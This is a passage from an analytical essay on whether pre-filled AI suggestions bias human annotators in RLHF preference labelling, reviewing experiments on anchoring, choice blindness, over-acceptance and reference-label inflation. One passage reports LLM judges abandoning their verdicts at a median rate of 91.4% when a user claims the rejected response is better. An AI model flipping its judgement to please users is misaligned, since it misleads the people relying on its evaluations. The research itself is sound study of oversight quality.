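| Spread of views | 60% A, 40% B | Neither; only the whole set of labels can be wrong |

If the tool had pre-filled A, Noor would have submitted A, as she would have done blind. That label would count as unbiased under the argument from the two premises, even though it rewards a false statement that she would reject if she checked it.

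The standard for judging whether a preference label is wrong depends on why the developer wants human labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives three reasons. A developer who wants evidence about facts should use checkable answers wherever they exist. One who wants the public to decide how a model behaves needs to know how people's views vary. One who wants annotators to apply the designers' own standards should compare the labels with what the designers would decide after careful review. In none of these cases is a quick judgement made without seeing the model's suggestion correct by default.

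### Preferences that form during the task

A stronger objection to the second premise is that annotators may have no settled preference for a pre-filled label to distort. Few people have a view on two explanations of leap years before they read them. They form one during the task, from whatever the task brings to their attention. Blind and pre-filled labels are then both products of the task's layout, which differs slightly between the two.

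Decades of research support the idea that people construct preferences in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews work showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People also view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference influences the preference they form. Similar effects appear in annotation. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators who first completed a step drawing on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, against 2.78 for a control group.

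Choosing can also change preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An annotator who accepts a pre-filled B on a close pair may therefore come to prefer B.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for the objection. The experiment tested choice blindness, the failure to notice when one's choice has been swapped for the alternative. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of these choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four pairs per person, the page showed the response the participant had rejected.

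Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91.0% went undetected, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. The interval should be somewhat wider because each person contributed four swaps. One participant chose a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

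The result is less relevant to pre-filled labels than it seems. When the swap appeared, participants no longer saw the two responses side by side and the page had no A or B label, so they had to remember which text they had picked. They also saw no suggestion before choosing, so the experiment measures inattention to their own earlier choice rather than anchoring. An annotator who can still see both responses may be more likely to notice a wrong label.

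The justifications also suggest that participants often kept their original preferences after the swap. In 34.5% of cases the justification matched the response the participant had chosen, and in 21.0% it matched the one shown as their choice. Another 35.5% were too vague to attribute to either. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, concludes from the results that the context of a task shapes preference labels without annotators noticing. The experiment with people supports the narrower conclusion that they often fail to notice or report when a system misstates their choice.

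### Testing whether a response is a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, offer a way to find out which labels the objection applies to. They distinguish four things that an annotator's response may be:

- a non-attitude, where the person has no view but answers anyway;
- a constructed preference, which the person puts together on the spot;
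- a measurement artefact, such as a misread task;
- a genuine preference, which may still be only partly formed.

Their tests check whether a person's answers are consistent. A project can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. They applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, these counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

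The PluriHarms ratings included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

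Their appendix suggests that filtering has a smaller effect than the 18.6% figure implies. They simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority flipped on 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, filtering out only the less consistent half would have flipped the majority on 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11%.

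The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from harmless to very harmful, so an annotator who separates mild from serious requests within a theme will look less consistent than one who rates the whole theme as harmful. Removing the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove some annotators who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

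An annotator who has no view will look perfectly consistent if they see the same pre-filled answer twice and accept it each time. Tests like these can therefore separate preferences from non-attitudes only if annotators label without seeing the pre-filled answers.

### Why a model's verdict is a poor influence

The objection defeats the second premise as it stands. The A that Noor chose blind was no more a settled preference than the B she chose with assistance, and the same will be true of everyone on many close pairs. But if preferences are so easily shaped, what shapes them matters even more, and a model's verdict is a poor influence because the developer collected the label to correct the model.

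Projects can make other influences cancel out. The order of the responses affects choices, for example, but a project can randomise it so that each response comes first equally often. A model's suggestions don't cancel out in this way, because they push annotators in the same direction whenever the same features recur. Suppose a model favours long responses for no good reason, and annotators have no settled view about length. Without the model's suggestions, they split evenly between long and short responses, and a reward model learns that length doesn't matter. Now suppose the tool pre-fills the longer response each time. If 40 of 100 annotators leave it in place and the other 60 still split evenly, 70 labels favour the longer response. The developer wanted to know whether the model was wrong to favour length, but the labels now appear to show that annotators favour it too.

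This reply only requires blind labels to be independent of the model, not to reveal a true preference, because even noisy labels can expose a model's errors if they don't contain the same errors.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses that drew on participants' personal information with responses that did not. With ordinary instructions for using memory, participants preferred the personalised response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. LLM judges and reward models chose the personalised response much more often than participants did, and a simple LLM judge predicted participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Pre-filling the judge's choice would have pushed participants towards personalisation when the study was meant to find out whether they wanted it.

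A model's verdict is not necessarily more settled than a person's, either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the preferences LLMs express depend on how the question is asked and which LLM answers it, and advises designers to check them against human judgements where possible. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so the useful comparison is which of the two is worse. Wu also tested LLM judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. When a user told them that the response they had rejected was much better, 13 models changed their verdicts at a median rate of 91.4%.

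Developers sometimes shape annotators' preferences on purpose, through training, written guidelines or the interface. When they do, they choose the criterion and can defend it, whereas a pre-filled label passes on whatever criterion the model has learned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which of a person's preferences should have authority when an AI system can influence them. An annotator's preference is a weak basis for correcting a model that helped produce it.

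The reply is weaker when the answer can be checked. A developer can verify the rule about 1900, and a pre-filled B that passes the check does not harm a dataset meant to record accuracy.

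## Experiments on judgements with no single right answer

Experiments support the first premise of the argument against pre-filled labels, which is that they change what annotators submit. Some of the changes are large. In most of these experiments, people sort texts by theme or opinion instead of choosing between two AI responses. The tasks still resemble preference labelling because there is no answer key and careful people can disagree about the answer.

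### How far labels move towards the model

The fullest evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara hired 350 crowdworkers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. One set of 200 quotes came from small groups in New York that discussed vaccines and local support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 themes, if any, applied to each quote, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody worked on more than one version.

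A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw themes proposed by GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain line of text, the same line marked as coming from an AI, or coloured highlights on the answer options.

Schroeder and colleagues treated a theme as the crowd's answer if at least three of the five annotators chose it. They then measured the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the crowd also chose. This share was 40% for the control group and between 81% and 87% for the groups that saw suggestions. The table also gives the results under stricter rules that required four or all five annotators to choose a theme. The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

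| Version of the task | At least 3 of 5 annotators | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (overlap with GPT-4) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's suggestions, as text (overlap with Llama) | 65% | 53% | 30% |

Annotators were unanimous most often when the tool highlighted GPT-4's themes. With highlighting, 38% of the themes were chosen by all five annotators, compared with 8% in the control group.

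The three formats differed by only six points under the three-of-five rule, so telling people that the suggestions came from an AI cannot have mattered much, although some of those who saw the plain line may have guessed the source. Saved clicks don't explain the result either, at least in the two text versions, because annotators still had to find and select each suggested theme themselves. They may, however, have saved effort by reading the quote less closely.

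Crowdworkers might be unusually easy to influence, so a smaller experiment with experts is a useful check. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four international policy experts to label interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics from a list of 20 to every paragraph of two transcripts, one with GPT-4's topics already marked and one without. Each of the four transcripts was labelled once with GPT-4's topics and once without them.

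Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% on unmarked transcripts and 71.5% on marked ones. All four experts agreed with the model more when they saw its topics, but the size of the increase varied widely. One expert went from 59.6% to 62.2% and another from 29.0% to 84.4%. Some of that variation may come from the transcripts, because each expert's marked and unmarked transcripts were of different interviews.

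The evidence from four people is weaker than the reported p-value of about one in a hundred trillion suggests. The significance test treated every paragraph as a separate observation, but paragraphs labelled by the same expert are not independent. The design also lacks a baseline, because no two experts labelled the same transcript unaided. It is therefore unclear whether they would have agreed with each other any more than they agreed with GPT-4.

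The experts had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage, using four other interviews, and GPT-4 influenced that work too. Two experts started from 22 topics proposed by GPT-4, mostly merged or deleted them, and ended with a joint list of 12. The other two started without a list and ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them civil society advocacy and policing and surveillance. Suggestions can therefore limit which options people think of, as well as affect which one they choose. An annotator who starts from a model's critique of a chatbot response could similarly overlook faults that the critique leaves out.

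Suggestions can also make annotators agree more with each other. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people label social media comments about the housing market in two rounds. They labelled how concerned the writer was and what the writer thought made housing more or less affordable. In the second round, the annotators corrected labels that an LLM had already assigned. They agreed with each other much more in that round, and the mix of labels changed significantly.

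The assisted round came second, so practice could explain some of the extra agreement, but it explains the changed mix of labels less well. A difference in the comments between rounds probably does not explain that change either, because the LLM's own labels showed no similar shift. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-filling erodes the subjectivity that human annotators are supposed to contribute.

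### A rare theme and a higher score

Changes to individual labels can alter the conclusions people draw from a dataset. In the New York conversations, the control group found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccine decisions on the list. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19 quotes, which put it level with "Getting back to normal". From these two sets of labels, a health department would draw opposite conclusions about whether data mattered to these residents.

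Neither count is known to be right. GPT-4 may have applied the theme too freely, for instance to any quote that mentioned a statistic. But newcomers who have to keep 20 themes in mind may overlook one, and the suggestion may have reminded them of it, in which case they were right to trust it. The experiment compared their labels with those of another crowd of newcomers, rather than those of the community workers who devised the themes.

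Schroeder and colleagues also used the crowd's labels as the reference standard, or ground truth, for scoring the models. Their score was F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference standard confirms, and recall is the share of the reference standard's labels that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the crowd finds a theme in 10 quotes, and the model marks 20 quotes that include 8 of those 10. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8, and its F1 score is 0.53 out of a possible 1. A model that marked nearly everything would have low precision, and one that marked only the safest cases would have low recall, so neither would get a high score.

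GPT-4's average score across the themes was .47 against the control group's labels and .79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 when its own suggestions had guided the annotators. In Choi and colleagues' study with experts, GPT-4's precision similarly rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. Such gains are expected when the reference labels are partly copied from the model being scored.

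The gain varied widely between themes. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from .20 to .76, whereas its score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was .81 both times. The unaided crowd already agreed with GPT-4 about the second theme, so the model's suggestions made little difference. Scores were therefore inflated most where people's unaided labels differed most from the model's, which is also where independent human labels would have been most informative.

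A second model would have been a poor substitute for those labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference standard, Llama scored .62, higher than either model scored against the unaided crowd. The two models' labels seem to reflect a similar interpretation of the themes, which differed from the crowd's.

### Time and confidence

Annotators worked more slowly with suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that they would work faster. The control group averaged 54.3 seconds per annotation, compared with about 78 seconds for the groups that saw text suggestions and 66.2 seconds for the group that saw highlighted answers. On a second set of 200 quotes, taken from conversations held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election, the average also rose, from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds.

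These times are hard to compare, because the assisted groups also answered an extra question about each quote, on whether the suggestions were helpful and accurate. If answering it took 12 seconds, that would account for the whole difference between the control group and the group with highlighted answers. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that suggestions save time, but it doesn't show that they slow people down either.

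Annotators still found the suggestions helpful, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). In the New York experiment, they also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. Their performance on built-in comprehension checks did not change significantly. However, the checks used themes on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial run, so they could detect inattention but not GPT-4's influence on close calls.

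Leaving out one expert who had been interrupted, Choi's policy experts covered an average of 96.4 words a minute unaided and 225 with GPT-4's topics marked. The faster speed is close to that at which most adults read silently, so it leaves little time to weigh up 20 topics. But of the three experts whose times counted, the one who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, was also the only one whose agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed. This could be chance, since each expert had only one transcript in each setting, but it suggests that speed alone is a poor way to detect copying.

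### Studies that found little bias

Other researchers have looked for bias from suggestions and found less of it. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues randomly divided 21 social science students into three groups of seven. The students labelled German tweets as unrelated to the government's Covid measures, or as neutral, supportive or critical comments on them. One group worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets that four experts had labelled. The third group started with the same model, but in the second round it also learned from each student's own answers.

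Students who saw the model's suggestions agreed with the experts more often, but the results do not show whether they judged the tweets better or copied the suggestions. On 60 of the tweets with expert labels, the unaided group matched the experts 71% of the time, the group with the fixed model 91%, and the group with the updated model 83%. These 60 tweets came from the same 200 that the model had learned from, and 97% of the fixed model's suggestions for them matched the experts' labels, so a student who copied every one of those suggestions would have scored 97%.

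The students' corrections are better evidence that they used their own judgement. The model was right about only 68% of tweets outside its training data, and students in the fixed-model group accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. They changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". One such tweet reported that Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip, and the word "measures" had probably caused the wrong suggestion. Tilman Beck and colleagues conclude from the steady acceptance rate that the students remained critical. The steady rate does rule out a growing habit of accepting suggestions, but students who trusted the model too much from the start would also have had a steady rate.

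The model's most common mistake was to class unrelated tweets as comments, and this tendency may still have affected the students' labels. Students without suggestions classed 34.6% of their new tweets as comments and 40.1% as unrelated, while those with the fixed model classed 41.5% as comments and 32.7% as unrelated. Each student labelled different tweets, and the groups were small, so chance may account for part of the difference. The experts had also classed 44.5% of their tweets as comments, so the students may have learned from the suggestions to use the categories as the experts did. Whether the change counts as a bias depends on whether the students' views or the experts' are the standard.

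One student in the updated-model group averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Every other student averaged at least seven seconds. Tilman Beck and colleagues removed this student's labels, but a project that didn't record times would have kept the labels as human judgements.

They also cite several earlier studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators. Some of these studies involved tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where rules settle most cases. An expert who knows the rules can tell when a suggestion is wrong, which is harder with a matter of taste.

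Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, also judged the bias to be low, in a task closer to rating AI responses. Professional translators evaluated translations from English into German by marking each error as minor or major, then scoring the translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors but had not suggested a score. Translators could remove, change or add marks.

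Unaided translators marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage. Assisted translators ended up with 1.63, close to the 1.51 that the system had marked. The average score also fell, from 81.8 to 76.7, although the translators had chosen every score themselves. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks drew attention to the translations' faults. An annotator who reads a critique of one chatbot response may rate it lower for the same reason, even if the critique doesn't include a verdict.

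It is unclear which set of marks is more accurate. The designers made the system quick to report errors because deleting a false alarm takes less work than finding an unmarked error. The extra marks may therefore include real errors that unaided translators missed and false alarms that assisted translators left in place.

Zouhar and colleagues give two main arguments that bias was low. The first is that translators made as many edits at the end of the work as at the beginning, but as with the students, this only rules out a habit that grows over time. The second is based on a test in which the researchers replaced part of a translation with nonsense such as "squirrels are never" and left it unmarked. Assisted translators marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unaided translators, so they were evidently still reading. But they scored the spoiled version lower than the intact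 one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided translators. The test is also a better measure of attention than of independence, because a translator can notice nonsense and still accept a doubtful mark on a pronoun.

Where the system marked no errors, translators usually added none. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that the system finds most errors. Translators would produce the same pattern if they assumed that unmarked passages were fine, which the aviation researchers would call an error of omission. The test passages are some evidence against this second explanation, since translators found most of the unmarked nonsense in them, but nonsense is easier to spot than a poor choice of word.

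The time saving was also modest, with the time per passage falling from 58 seconds to 52. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but mainly because there were many more marks.

### Choosing between two options

Annotators comparing two responses can see both possible answers, so a suggestion can't remind them of an option they had overlooked. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested LLM judges for several biases and ran some of the same tests on people. In one of the tests on people, 75 crowdworkers each made 30 comparisons, judging 15 pairs of LLM responses twice. A false statement, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better", accompanied each pair, favouring one response the first time and the other response the second time.

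Workers followed the statement in 47% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The 25% figure implies that a pair counted only if the worker chose the response the statement favoured on both occasions, reversing their answer when the statement changed. A worker with a firm preference would never do this, while one choosing at random would do it one time in four.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the copying rate, the probability that a suggested answer sets the label in place of the annotator's own judgement. Call it a. If every worker who ignored the statement had a firm preference, none of their pairs would count, and a would be 47%. If they all picked at random instead, a quarter of their pairs would count by accident. Then

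a + (1 − a) × 0.25 = 0.47,

which gives a copying rate of about 29%. The true rate probably lies between 29% and 47%.

Another test suggests that not all of this was deference to the majority. In that test the added sentence was irrelevant, such as a remark that one system likes to eat apples and oranges, but workers still followed it, in the same sense, in 35% of cases. Mentioning a response may attract some choices to it. If so, the claim about other people's opinions added only about 12 percentage points.

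A claimed majority also differs from a model's verdict. If 85% of people really preferred one response, that would be strong evidence that it was better, and a worker who believed the claim would be right to give it weight. Low pay may also have encouraged workers to rely on the claims. Koo and colleagues paid $2.50 for 30 comparisons, or about 8 cents each, whereas the annotators for *PRIMEAPE* earned about $5 per pair. On the other hand, workers saw contradictory claims about the same pair, and those who noticed had reason to ignore both. An ordinary pre-filled label would not come with a contradictory one.

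Seeing numbers can also influence how people compare options. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues' *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. It loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants then saw pairs of short paths and said which showed better behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no numbers (42 people after exclusions), the points each path earned (39), or each path's regret (43), which is the points its moves wasted compared with the best possible play.

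A path can be better on points but worse on regret. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, while another makes three moves towards it and collects none. The first path earns −1 point and the second −3, so the first is better on points. But the first path leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than the second does. After subtracting its two-point lead, the first path is four points worse overall, so the second is better on regret.

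Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw them, people's choices fitted the number on their screen significantly better than the control group's choices did. All three groups had learned the same rules and point values, yet they gave different preference labels depending on what the screen displayed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as a way to improve preference data. Training methods assume a rule for how people choose, and the researchers usually learned a better reward function after nudging people towards that rule. They taught participants to calculate one of the numbers in one further experiment and reworded the question in another. Both changes could shift preferences, though not in every version.

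The researchers computed the numbers in the first experiment from the game's real point values, so the numbers were correct. People were right to trust them, and the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted wrong ones. Developers have no true values for chatbot responses, so they could only display scores from an imperfect reward model. If annotators followed those scores as readily, their labels would match the reward model more closely whether or not it was right.

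### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested pre-filled preference labels directly, though one would be simple to design. Annotators would compare pairs of chatbot responses, and a random half of the annotators would see a model's choice already selected.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) comes closest. In one of its tasks, raters compared two AI responses, either unaided or with AI help that recommended one response and gave arguments for it. In one example, the user had asked, "Have there been studies on the opposite?" The person who had the original conversation preferred Response A, as did three unaided raters, each reporting 50% confidence. The AI help recommended B and included the objection that A's closing questions about a movie seemed out of place. All three raters who saw this help chose B, as did all three who saw a differently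 structured version. One rater in each of these two groups reported 100% confidence.

The example shows that such reversals can happen but not how often, because the paper presents it as a case where assisted and unaided raters split completely. It is also unclear whether the reversal was a mistake, because the raters could not see the earlier part of the conversation, which might have explained the questions about the movie. The AI's objection sounded reasonable partly because that context was missing, and the raters could not check it.

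The paper's other example was a yes-or-no question about whether someone had tried to hide the real basis for a trade. All three unaided raters answered no. The AI help offered an argument for each answer without showing how the model ranked them. All three assisted raters answered yes, the wrong answer but the one the model ranked higher, and they were less confident than the unaided raters.

The other experiments only partly fill this gap. Some of the effect in Schroeder's experiment may have come from reminding people of themes they had missed. That can't happen when both options are visible, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on comparisons. But many comparisons are close, and an annotator with no strong preference has little reason to overrule a suggestion. Koo's estimate of 29% to 47% comes from comparisons of AI responses, but the experiment tested the influence of a claimed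 majority, and the pay was very low. *Human-AI Complementarity* found that raters also over-relied on a model's judgement in fact-checking, even though they could look for the right answer.

None of these experiments involved well-paid annotators who spend 12 minutes comparing two responses and write down their reasons. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might behave differently from crowdworkers, and the four policy experts varied too much to settle the question. A large developer could easily afford to test this. At $5 a pair, 1,000 blind comparisons and 1,000 with a pre-filled choice would cost $10,000.

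## Experiments on tasks with a known answer

When a task has no single right answer, researchers cannot tell whether a suggestion misled annotators or helped them notice something they would have missed. With an answer key, each pre-filled label is either right or wrong, so researchers can separately count over-acceptance (leaving a wrong label in place) and over-correction (changing a right one).

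Suppose an annotator reviews 100 pre-filled labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Pre-filled label is right | Pre-filled label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator keeps it | 76 | 8 (over-acceptance) |
| Annotator changes it | 4 (over-correction) | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Each rate is a share of the labels on which that mistake was possible:

over-acceptance rate = wrong labels kept / all wrong labels = 8/20 = 40%

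over-correction rate = right labels changed / all right labels = 4/80 = 5%

The annotator handled 76 + 12 = 88 of the 100 labels correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Someone who approved every label without reading it would have scored 80%. Accuracy also depends on how many of the model's labels are right. If only 40 of the 100 had been right, an annotator with the same two rates would have scored 74%.

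### Ten tables of emissions data

Jacob Beck and colleagues measured both rates in their experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each person saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether one greenhouse gas figure per table was correct. Each figure was for a certain year and "scope" and was attributed to "the AI". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions. The workers could see these definitions throughout, and experts had already worked out the right figures.

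No AI took part. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. This gave them control over where the errors fell. They then varied three things at random:

- Some annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
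- Half of the annotators could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Everyone saw the same suggestions for these, four wrong and three right.

Annotators who had to type a value made fewer corrections. They left more wrong suggestions in place but also changed fewer right ones, and the two effects roughly balanced. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra work therefore made people less willing to change any suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

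Ruth saved effort in the same way with the wool jumper, but saving effort may not be the whole reason here. An annotator who has to find a better figure may check the table again, fail to find one, and realise that the suggestion was right. Over-correction would then fall because the annotator checked more, not less.

The other two treatments had no clear effect. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make annotators noticeably more suspicious of the next seven, and seeing three right ones did not make them more trusting. This may be partly because some annotators did not notice the early errors. The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It was small, and most people could expect to miss it, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that annotators were already doing their best and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy. Consistent with this, annotators spent an average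 of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, the researchers had asked some participants about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. People with favourable views left more wrong suggestions uncorrected. Sceptics changed more suggestions, including more of the right ones, but were still more accurate overall. The pattern held in the regression. But the survey covered only 1,230 of the 2,784 annotators. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts could be responsible.

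The sceptics' higher accuracy is also partly due to the design. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so an annotator who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. Few labelling projects would use a model that bad. For example, a trusting annotator who accepts 40% of wrong labels and changes 10% of right ones would score 73% on the seven tables, while a sceptic with rates of 25% and 20% would score 77%. If 90% of the suggestions were right, the trusting annotator would score 87% and the sceptic about 80%, so a project manager who hired sceptics because of this experiment could end up with worse labels.

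The biggest gap in the study is the lack of a group that worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge they could not include. The experiment shows how the design of a review task and the attitudes of the reviewers change the two rates, but not the total effect of pre-filling. For example, an annotator who confuses Scope 1 with Scope 2 might well have copied the wrong figure from the table without a suggestion.

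### From word classes to sentence structure

Linguists had been correcting machine-made labels for decades by then. Annotators used this method to build the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text labelled for grammar. According to results published in 1993, tagging words by hand as nouns, verbs and so on took twice as long as correcting a program's tags, and it produced twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors. Projects in German, French and Arabic then followed the Penn Treebank's example.

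Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked more closely for side effects. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected machine tags for the same sentences, half of them tagged by a program that got 96.4% of words correct and half by one that got 81.6% correct. Fort and Sagot scored the results against the Penn Treebank's tags.

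The weaker annotator's accuracy improved with both programs, rising from 94.1% to 97.1% with the better one. The stronger annotator's accuracy stayed about the same with the better program but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the worse one, or from about 10 errors to about 22 in a sample of 523 words. Fort and Sagot describe the new errors as so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand. Help that makes a weak annotator more accurate can therefore make a strong one less accurate, which an average of the two would have hidden.

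The kind of error changed too. The stronger annotator's mistakes were scattered when tagging by hand but became systematic when working from the better program's tags. For example, the annotator called a past participle an adjective, as the program often did. Two people and 50 sentences are a small sample, and the annotators had seen the sentences before. But familiarity should have helped them in the assisted round, which makes the stronger annotator's decline harder to dismiss. The answer key was also imperfect, as Fort and Sagot judged some of that annotator's unaided tags to be better than the reference.

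Medical projects reported less trouble. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014) tested how pre-filled labels affected speed and bias in annotating clinical trial announcements. Beck and colleagues cite this work among studies suggesting that pre-filling gives high-quality data, but point out that such studies often measure quality by how well annotators agree. Two annotators who leave the same wrong label in place also agree. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, in which two annotators marked identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports, also reports that pre-filling saved time and made little difference to quality, but warns that a poorer tool might do harm.

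*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence of bias. The study used five students with months of practice in labelling sentence structure, and two parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. For each of 360 sentences from learners' essays, one student labelled the structure from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students reviewed parser output, one from the Turbo parser and the other from the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

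This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the connection and its type right, judged against each set.

| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels, reviewed by another student | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed by a student | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed by a student | 84.4 | 87.9 |

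The parsers scored equally well against the students' own labels, but each one beat the other on labels that had started as its own output. A laboratory that compared them on corrected Turbo output would conclude that Turbo was more than four points better. Each parser also scored higher on the other's corrected output than on the students' own labels. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to tendencies the two parsers share.

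Higher scores could also mean that the parsers had saved students from slips. To test whether the corrected labels were worse, Berzak and colleagues asked the fifth student for each sentence, who had not worked on it, to rank the competing labels without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the human-based label in 74% to 85% of cases, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had given the answer. Most of the damage therefore came from mistakes specific to one parser.

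Saved keystrokes cannot explain much of this, because to approve a word's labels a reviewer had to delete a mark placed beside the word to prevent passive acceptance. Reviewers are also unlikely to have deferred to a machine, unless they guessed which labels came from a parser. The remaining explanations are anchoring and perhaps the mental effort saved by accepting an existing label. The comparison favours the human-based labels in one way, because two people had worked on each of them and only one on each parser-based label.

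That review by a second person may also help explain why Berzak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the Penn Treebank's makers, who compared corrected tags with unreviewed hand tagging. Annotators' response to bad suggestions may also vary. In Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff's *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of labelling an Alsatian dialect, annotators adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed, and quality stayed high. Making that adjustment seems easier when a program is plainly bad at an unfamiliar dialect than when it is nearly always right.

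### A yes-or-no question about a million pictures

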